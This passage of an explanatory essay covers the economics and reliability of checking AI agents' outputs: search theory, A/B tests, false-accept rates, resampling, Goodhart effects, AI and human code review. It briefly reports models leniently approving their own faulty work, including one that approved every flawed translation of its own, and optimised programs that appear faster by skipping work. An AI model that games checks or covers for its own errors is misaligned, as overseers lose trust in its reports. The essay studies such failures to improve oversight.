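The effect is large for heavy-tailed values. Suppose a user can inspect as many competing outputs as they like at $40 each, and the outputs are worth $300 on average. If the values have a thin, exponential tail, the user should stop at the first output worth more than about $604, which takes 7.5 checks on average. If they follow the Pareto distribution with a tail exponent a of 1.5, the user should wait for one worth $2,500, which takes 125 checks on average. At a = 1.1, the formula gives a reservation value of about $6 billion. No web page design is worth that much, so in practice the reservation value depends on where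 the tail ends, which is rarely clear from past outputs.

Long shots lose this advantage when all the outputs are attempts at the same problem. If an agent returns twenty attempted proofs of one theorem, R is the same for each, so ranking them by R − k/p means starting with the proof that has the highest chance of success per dollar of checking.

The model also assumes that the boxes are independent, which twenty attempts by one agent are not. If the agent misread the problem, all twenty proofs may contain the same mistake, and a user who has found it in the first three should think less of the other seventeen. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out this kind of learning. For correlated boxes, Beyhaghi and Cai report that a modified version of his rule stays within a constant factor of the best fixed order of inspection when the goal is to minimise total cost. No efficient method can guarantee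 this when the goal is to maximise value.

### Which outputs to trust unchecked

Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before taking what is in it. That rule suits proofs, but a user can often use ordinary work without checking it closely. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, adds the option of taking a box without opening it.

Each output then has a second threshold, its *backup value* b, which solves

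k = E[max(b − X, 0)].

The right-hand side is the loss the user avoids by inspecting an output and rejecting it if it is worse than what they already have. With one output left, the user should take it unchecked if the best alternative is worth less than b, inspect it if the alternative is worth between b and the reservation value, and otherwise keep the alternative.

When each check costs $40, the ordinary output's backup value is $200 and the long shot's is about $40. The best plan is to check the long shot and, if it fails, use the ordinary output without checking it. This earns $608 on average, about $40 more than checking both. By the break-even rule, the user should check the ordinary output before using it if an error in it would do more than $200 of damage.

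Doval proved that Weitzman's order remains best whenever the outputs with higher reservation values have lower backup values, as they do here. An output whose value varies widely is more worth inspecting than a steady one, and riskier to accept unchecked. So a user with limited time for checking should spend it on the long shots, including those that look too good to be true, rather than on routine work.

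The order can change when one output is better on both measures. In Doval's example, a student chooses between school A, which is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, and school B, which is worth 0 or 3. If the student has to visit a school before enrolling, they should visit A first. If they can enrol without a visit, they should visit B first, because if B is worth 0 they can enrol at A and save the cost of a second visit.

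Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019) report in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that no simple ranking solves this problem when there are many outputs. It is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case exactly. A simpler plan is to choose at most one output in advance as the unchecked fallback and apply Weitzman's rule to the others. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the best plan of this type always achieves at least 80% of the value of the optimal plan.

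### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Checks in stages make the tail matter even when values add up. Take two types of output that are both worth $250 on average. One is the long shot. The other, a steady output, is worth $500 half the time and otherwise nothing. If a full check costs $300, neither is worth checking. Now suppose a $10 test passes every right output and 5% of the wrong ones, and the user gives a full check only to those that pass:

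| | Steady output | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Share that passes the $10 test | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Average cost of both checks | $167.50 | $26.40 |
| Average profit | $82.50 | $223.60 |

The long shot is now nearly three times as profitable as the steady output, because few long shots reach the expensive stage. This advantage depends on the cheap test rejecting most wrong outputs. If it passed 80% of them, the long shot would make no profit.

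Beyhaghi and Cai report that Weitzman's rule still works when outputs compete and each must pass every stage before anyone can use it. Each output has a reservation value for the stage it has reached, and the user always continues with the output with the highest value.

How thorough should the quick check be? Internet companies face a version of this question when they decide how many users to include in an *A/B test*, which shows a change to a random group of users and compares the results with everyone else's. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that the answer depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes.

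*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), the first draft of the paper, models a firm with a stock of ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. The ideas vary in true quality, and the average idea does slight harm, so the firm won't adopt one without evidence. A test on n users measures an idea's quality with a random error of typical size σ/√n (the standard error), where σ depends on how much users vary. The firm adopts every idea that looks beneficial after its test, and its total gain is the sum of the gains from those ideas. It can run a few large tests or many small ones.

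Suppose the firm takes the second course and adopts only ideas whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch almost every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors, or 7σ/√n. If the effects have a Pareto tail with exponent a, the value of the ideas above that line is proportional to

n^((a − 1)/2).

When a is below 3, the power is less than 1, so doubling the size of a test less than doubles the value it yields. The firm gains more by splitting the users between two ideas. At a = 1.5, testing twice as many ideas, each on half as many users, yields about 68% more value. At a = 4, it yields about 29% less, because a small test is too noisy to detect the modest effects that make up most of the value. Azevedo and colleagues prove that 3 is the dividing line for small tests under more general conditions.

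They applied the model to 1,466 tests of changes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with about 20 million users in the average test. They measured quality by the share of searches in which people found what they were looking for. For this measure, they estimated that a was 1.15, far below 3. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would have raised the gains by 18.5%, if the extra ideas were as good as the others.

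In a later version of the paper, quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, that increase is 17%, and the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. The extra ideas may not be hard to find. In one area of Bing, about 20% of developed ideas failed an earlier screening by human raters and never reached an A/B test. In a preliminary analysis, the raters' scores barely predicted how ideas did with real users, so the screening may have discarded ideas as good as the ones it passed.

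When the same changes were judged by two measures of whether people kept using Bing over the long run, the estimates of a were instead about 4, which favours large tests. The tail therefore depends on how success is measured as much as on the ideas being tested, and a team that switches from counting passed tests to counting customers may need a different way of checking. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing figures to newer products or other fields.

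However, a thin tail doesn't always call for a few large tests. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows that if idea quality follows a normal distribution, the value of a test grows faster than its size at first and more slowly later, so a size in between gives the most value per user. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) found that a firm should run as many tests of that size as its users allow, and if it runs out of ideas, divide its users equally among all of them. Netflix's results fit normal distributions, but the calculation suggested that the company should test many more ideas on smaller groups. The result assumes that extra tests add no overhead, which is less realistic for a reviewer who has to understand a task before judging any attempt at it. Because of that start-up time,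 a check has a minimum sensible length whether the tail is thin or fat.

### Does the lesson apply to agents?

When a few outputs hold most of the value, it makes sense to test every output briefly if quick tests can reveal the large wins. If an agent proposes 200 ways to speed up a program, a one-minute timing run will reveal a tenfold improvement, though it may miss a gain of 2%. If most of the value is in the tenfold improvements, the user should time all 200 rather than study ten in depth. The memory-error detector that Carlini and colleagues used works similarly, because harmless code rarely sets it off.

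It doesn't apply when a wrong output can look as good as a right one. In an A/B test, an idea with no effect has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing five standard errors above zero, so an extreme result is strong evidence of a real effect. A quick read of a proof has no such property. A false proof of a famous theorem claims exactly as much as a true one, and the fatal step may be on page 40. Skimming 200 such proofs mostly tells the reader which are well written. Unless a computer can check the proofs, the user has to choose a few and read them properly. (How a faulty check distorts the selection is the subject of the next section.)

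Even A/B tests can show huge effects that aren't real. Azevedo and colleagues removed tests with signs of technical faults, such as groups of the wrong size, because a few such errors could make a thin-tailed set of ideas look heavy-tailed. The same could happen with agents. For example, a program that an agent has made a hundred times faster may have stopped doing part of its job.

If the tests are sound, modest gains deserve more suspicion than large ones. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculated how much a firm should discount measured effects when the distribution of effects has a heavy tail. Most ideas do almost nothing, so a small measured gain is probably luck and deserves a large discount, while a very large one is probably real.

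If adopting an idea costs nothing, the firm in the paper's example should adopt anything that measures at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. Making adoption five times as expensive raises it only to 3.61. Most of an agent's outputs also cost something to adopt. For example, somebody has to maintain every code change that a team accepts. A user with a heavy-tailed set of outputs should therefore be willing to test almost anything briefly but accept few of the marginal successes.

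### Learning the average from a pilot

All these rules assume that the user knows how the values are distributed. A team trying out a new agent doesn't know the distribution and won't learn much about it from a short pilot.

A small trial often includes none of the rare wins, and one that does include a win tends to overestimate the average value. If the team checks 20 of the long shots above, which are worth $250 on average, it has about a 90% chance of finding no win and estimating the average at zero. If it does find a win, its estimate will be at least $2,500, which is ten times the true average.

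A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems that a search isn't worthwhile. At $40 a check, long shots are worth checking if their success rate is above k/W, which is only 0.08%. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/r failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below r. Here, that takes about 3,750 failures and costs $150,000. In general, the cost is (3W/k) × k, or 3W, so showing that a search for one type of prize isn't worthwhile costs about three times the prize, whatever the price of a check.

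Few teams need that much certainty, and a team with some prior idea of the agent's ability can stop much earlier. Suppose the team starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to have a 0.5% success rate or to be useless. After 20 failures, the chance that it has the 0.5% rate has fallen only from 50% to 47.5%. After 100, it is still about 38%. Checking another output is worth the $40 it costs until about 330 failures, when the team has spent about $13,200. The team should continue somewhat longer if many more outputs are waiting, because a single win would show that the rest are worth checking too.

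The answer changes if the team is more sceptical and gives the agent only a 5% chance of being any good. The first check is then worth $12.50 on average and costs $40, so the pilot makes sense only if there are enough further outputs for a success to pay for the search. Two teams can look at the same 20 failures and reasonably disagree about whether to go on, almost entirely because they started with different beliefs about the agent.

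Even very large testing programmes have long gaps between their best results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, describe a small change to how Bing displayed ads that raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. An engineer made the change in a few days, but the idea had waited for months because nobody saw its value. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, yet simple changes with this much effect turn up only once every few years, so a one-year pilot could easily find none.

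Estimating the average value of an output gets harder when both the frequency and the size of wins are unknown. For values with finite variance, halving the typical error in the estimate takes four times as many outputs. For a Pareto distribution, it takes eight times as many when the tail exponent a is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when a is 1.1.

Calculating the average from an estimate of the tail exponent a has the same difficulty. Azevedo and colleagues had 1,466 tests, but few of them were in the tail. They estimated a at 1.15 in 2018 and used about 1.31 in their 2019 paper. In a Pareto distribution, the top 1% would hold 55% of the value if a were 1.15 and 34% if it were 1.31.

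A team can do better by pooling its results with those from similar tasks, which is how Azevedo and colleagues learned what to expect from a new idea at Bing. It can also estimate the frequency and size of wins separately, and base the size on evidence from outside the pilot, such as what buyers have paid for comparable work. Without outside evidence, a team could justify any number of failures by imagining a large enough win, since a win ten times larger would offset ten times as many failures.

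## What happens when the check itself makes mistakes?

A check can reject a good output, which wastes a win, or accept a wrong one, which is called a *false accept*. When wins are rare, false accepts usually lower the quality of the accepted outputs more than mistaken rejections do, because there are many more wrong outputs than good ones.

Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are good before anyone checks them. Let t be the chance that the check passes a good output, and f the *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The share of accepted outputs that are good is then

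bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 1% of outputs are wins and the check passes 90% of them. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| False-accept rate | Wins accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The check in the top row is right 95% of the time, but about five in six of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If it accepted every win instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted outputs that are good would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving its false-accept rate would raise that share to 27%.

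Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is good by t/f, where t is the share of good outputs the check accepts and f is the share of bad ones it accepts. If t is 90% and f is 5%, the factor is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, so 15% of accepted outputs are good. A second check of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises that share to 77%, but only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If the second check repeats the first one's verdicts, the share stays at 15%.

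A pile of outputs that is 15% good can still be worth accepting. It contains 5.5 wrong outputs for every win, so accepting all of it is profitable if a win is worth more than 5.5 times what a false accept costs, as it is when a win is worth $20,000 and an error costs $500.

The formula also limits the earlier advice to test many ideas briefly, which relied on a test that almost no useless idea passes. A quick check that passes one wrong output in twenty is much less use for finding rare wins. *NOVA* (2026), which models AI-driven discovery, concludes that effort per check should rise as new valid discoveries get rarer, if more effort lowers the false-accept rate. (A formal proof, which a computer can verify line by line, brings that rate close to zero.)

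### Trying again until something passes

Because agents are cheap to run, a user can keep generating outputs until one passes the check. This makes an acceptance more likely but no more reliable. Each attempt passes with probability s = bt + (1 − b)f, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that the first output to pass is wrong with probability (1 − b)f/s, however many attempts it took. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a good output after at most N attempts:

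(bt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted outputs that are good, and N doesn't affect it. With the 5% check:

| Attempts allowed | Something passes | A good output passes first | A wrong output passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 45% | 7% | 38% |
| 50 | 95% | 15% | 80% |

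In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether repeated attempts let weak models match strong ones on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. For most models they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and for MBPP they generated 50 per task. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

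Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false accepts. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing scored 0, with no penalty for extra attempts. When a false accept lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty the best limit was zero.

For a single task, the reliability of accepted outputs doesn't depend on the number of attempts. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and then even free attempts can do harm. Suppose the agent gets half of all tasks right 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and the user applies the 5% check above. Of the outputs that pass on the first attempt, 86% are good. Most of the easy tasks soon pass and drop out, so only 19% of the outputs that first pass on the tenth attempt are good. If a false accept costs four times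 what a good output earns, an output is worth accepting only when it is more than 80% likely to be good. That likelihood is 80.4% on the second attempt and 72% on the third, so the user should stop after two attempts.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that mathematical answers that had passed an automatic check were more often wrong when the problem had needed more attempts. Human experts re-examined these answers and judged 28% of them wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The better of two AI judges found only about half of these errors.

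The effect varies a lot between models. Stroebl and colleagues found that false accepts rose steeply with more attempts for one Llama model and only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, but they could not explain the difference.

In later work, Iyengar suggests choosing the number of attempts from a small pilot in which the user knows the right answers. Across several benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one of them. In one case, an agent that got a single try at real software issues solved 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% when an AI check filtered its work. The check rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

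A pilot also has to be repeated when the agent changes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that AI checkers are also worse at detecting errors from stronger models. The explanation it offers is that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, which strong models seldom do.

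This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many *accepted* programs were wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass the check, about 3% of its accepted outputs are wrong, compared with about 12% for a model that is right 10% of the time and gets 1.5% of its wrong answers through. So the stronger model is still the better choice. But a user who switched to it and assumed that the false-accept rate was still 1.5% would expect about 0.2% of accepted outputs to be wrong, roughly a twentieth of the true figure.

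### Picking the highest score

Many checks score outputs instead of passing or failing them, and the user keeps the output with the highest score. The score is V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. A high score can come from a large V or a large X, and the tails of the distributions of V and X determine which is more likely.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the heavy-tailed case, the average true value of these high scorers falls back to the average of all outputs, so selecting by extreme scores is no better than picking at random. The theorem has four conditions:

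- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*: for large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as one error is. Roughly, a huge total comes from one huge error, not two fairly large ones.
- V has a clearly lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. If the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then the average true value of outputs scoring above t grows without limit. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on the ratio. Exponential errors don't, because their ratio stays constant, and neither theorem covers them.

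Suppose an agent writes thousands of versions of a program to make it faster, and none is really more than ten times faster. A timing test is accurate except for one version in a thousand, which skips most of the work and seems a hundred times faster. Every measured speedup above tenfold is then an error, and testing more versions produces more of these errors.

The outcome is less bleak when value is heavy-tailed. For Pareto distributions, the fourth condition requires the tail exponent of V to exceed that of X by more than 1. If the outputs' values have an exponent of 1.5, the errors would need an exponent below 0.5, which is an extraordinarily heavy tail. With more moderate errors, most top scores can be false, but the highest-scoring outputs are still the best place to look. Suppose values start at $100 with an exponent of 1.5, and the check overestimates each by an amount that also starts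 at $100, with an exponent of 1.1. Only about 6% of the outputs that score above $100,000 are worth that much, yet the group's average true value is about $18,000, compared with $300 for all outputs. Such a list is worth taking seriously, but every item on it needs a second check by another method.

It is mostly unknown how heavy-tailed the errors of real checks are. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score text during the training of language models, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. Iyengar's results depended strongly on the task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many AI checkers gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when AI judges voted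 to accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than asking one randomly chosen judge.

### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

An expert's review of one GDPval task cost $86. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, a session cost under two cents at list prices. If the AI's review were nearly as good as the expert's, the cost of checking would barely affect the expected value of the agent's output.

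The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received one-page briefs with nine figures from three companies' filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time, and its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

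When Lijo told it the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked everything in every review and missed no errors. It very rarely checked only some of the material, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes in later losses. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

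The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. If the 3% error rate Lijo supplied had been accurate, it would also have been right to skip the check, because that rate is below break-even. The problem was that the rate was wrong. A company could unknowingly make the same mistake by copying an error rate from a model's marketing into its reviewer's instructions.

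Lijo also tested whether a cheap model plus a reviewer could replace a stronger model. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the briefs and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone and took 3.2 times as long. Neither arrangement let an error through, but Haiku had made no errors in 140 briefs, so the review had nothing to catch. The experiment covers only one reviewer on one simple task where nine lookups settle every question, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

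Code is harder to check. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way, so a team would rate it much higher by its comments than by the defects it missed.

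These defects had all got into real projects, presumably past human reviewers, so they are probably harder to find than average, although human reviewers miss many defects too. Newer models than those tested, such as GPT-5.2, may also do better. But a reviewer that catches a third of defects has a false-accept rate of two-thirds. Even if it never rejected good work, the share of good outputs would rise from 30% before review to only 39% among those it approved, or from 1% to 1.5%.

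Pushing a reviewer to find more problems can make its reviews less reliable. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers designed to find every hidden issue could bury the real ones among spurious findings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make them do so more often.

False alarms do real damage when the reviewer can also rewrite the work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 review programs for 116 competition problems without running them:

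| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5, a large gain. But that combination cost $0.44 a task, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and got slightly more right. As in Lijo's test, anyone with access to the stronger model would have done better to have it do the work itself.

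### Do author and reviewer share blind spots?

Asking several AI reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra votes make an accepted answer less likely to be right whenever they increase false accepts by a larger factor than true ones. On GPQA, by contrast, the extra votes cut false accepts by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

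Some overlap in errors comes from models resembling one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common for models from the same developer. It was also more common for more accurate models, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

A model may be especially lenient when checking its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient and some errors more convincing. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that translated old Python code into the current version of the language and sometimes changed what the code did. When the models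 reviewed their own translations, they caught about 68% of these changes overall. But one model approved all of its own faulty translations, in some cases after correctly explaining the difference between the two versions that had caused the error. The model that made the most such changes caught them all, so a model's error rate is a poor guide to how well it reviews itself.

To test whether a different reviewer helps, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A lightweight model from a third developer was no improvement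 on Claude. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less reliable.

When an AI reviews AI-written code, it usually belongs to the same product that wrote the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub that an AI agent had written and an AI had reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. People may also have reviewed many of these changes, and one product can run several models, so the figure doesn't show how many errors escaped. A team that uses one product for both jobs can estimate how many errors escape by planting known defects in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

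## How well do people find errors in code, and what does it cost?

Even the best AI reviewers missed about two-thirds of the defects in CR-Bench-v2, so a team that wants its agents' code checked properly will probably turn to people. Developers have checked each other's work for decades, and there is plenty of evidence on how well they do it.

In modern *code review*, the author of a change submits it through a tool that highlights what is new. Another developer, who rarely meets with the author, reads it, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for changes. The formal *inspections* that Michael Fagan described in 1976 took much more work. Reviewers prepared separately, met the author to go through the code line by line, and followed up after the author had fixed the defects. Researchers broadly agree that inspections were good at finding defects, but they were slow and awkward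 to arrange. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites earlier research which found that scheduling alone wasted a fifth of the time a traditional inspection took.

Code review at Google is especially light. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at the company, analysed about 9 million changes there in *Modern Code Review*. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the whole process took under four hours, compared with about 15 to 20 hours in earlier figures for AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, and the median reviewing time was 2.6 hours a week. Dividing the median time by the median number of changes gives a crude estimate of roughly 40 minutes a change.

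### What reviewers catch

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, so they knew how many there were to find, and asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review some of the programs. Without AI help, reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted issues and took an average of 42 minutes. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and about 14 of the 48 made it behave incorrectly.

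The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and the developers had never seen the programs. Reviewers who know the code probably do better. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed.

Only a small share of the comments in everyday code reviews are about defects. Finding defects was the top reason for doing reviews for 44% of the programmers in the survey, but when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 78 (14%) were about defects. Most of those concerned simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only five concerned security. Comments on making the code cleaner or more readable were twice as common as comments on defects. Similarly, of 44 Google developers whom Sadowski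 and colleagues surveyed about a recent change, two said reviewers had found a bug.

These are not detection rates, because reviewers can't comment on defects in a change that has none. Still, some developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed complained that reviewers look for easy errors, and one had often seen a reviewer comment on formatting but miss a security problem. Reviewers can comment on formatting without understanding a change well, but programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other goal of review.

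### Large changes and hurried reviews

Reviewers tend to do worse on larger changes. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which useful comments became less common as changes grew. At Google, the average number of comments per change peaked at 12.5, for changes of about 1,250 lines, or only one comment per 100 lines. In the experiment with planted issues, reviewers did worst on the two longest programs. However, only one of the two was clearly worse than the program used for comparison, and each program contained different issues. Tufano and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if it was in one of the first files they saw, which suggests that reviewers pay less attention as they go on.

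Complexity matters as well as length. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

The evidence on speed is weaker. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect when the review took longer, and less likely when the change touched many directories or they had done many reviews. But a reviewer who spots a flaw has to explain it and wait for a fix, so catching a defect also makes a review longer. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to set the reading time in advance.

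### How agents' pull requests fare

Maintainers, the people who run a software project, reject a larger share of pull requests written by agents than of those written by people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests by several agents in popular GitHub projects, and maintainers had merged 61% of them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with human ones from the same authors and projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude's and 91.0% of the human ones. The median time to merge was similar, at 1.23 hours for Claude's and 1.04 hours for the human ones. A developer who submits Claude's work to a familiar project has probably reviewed it first, which may explain much of the gap between 61% and 84%.

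Human baselines are becoming unreliable too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports removing 1,044 pull requests from the human-written part of AIDev, the dataset behind much of this research, after finding that agents had created some of them.

A merge rate is also a poor measure of how many changes are wrong. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which people classified rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed builds or tests. In another study, functional failures were the main problem among rejected changes that had review comments, but most rejected changes had no comments on the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found seven reasons for rejection that appeared only for agents' work. It also describes changes that failed because the agent couldn't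 see private data or code stored elsewhere.

The time to a decision is just as hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for merged attempts and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. Of the 480 rejections, 37% came within a day and without any human comment. A merge within an hour may mean that the fix was easy to check or that nobody checked it carefully, and some late closures result from an agent's own rule for dropping inactive work.

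Records from inside a company give a better view of what reviewers do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed a great deal:

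| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. So people seem to have taken at least as much care over the AI-written changes they read, but they read a smaller share of all changes.

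The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but defects can go unnoticed for months, and many never lead to a reversal.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Part of this fall may be harmless if AI reviewers now make the routine comments.

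All these figures for agents' work come from public records or from outside researchers. The company that He and colleagues studied supplied data but took no part in the analysis. Telemetry from companies that sell coding tools needs more caution. For example, He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Microsoft sells such tools, and the figure counts output without showing how many errors reviewers caught. (Whether developers save time overall is the subject of the next section.)

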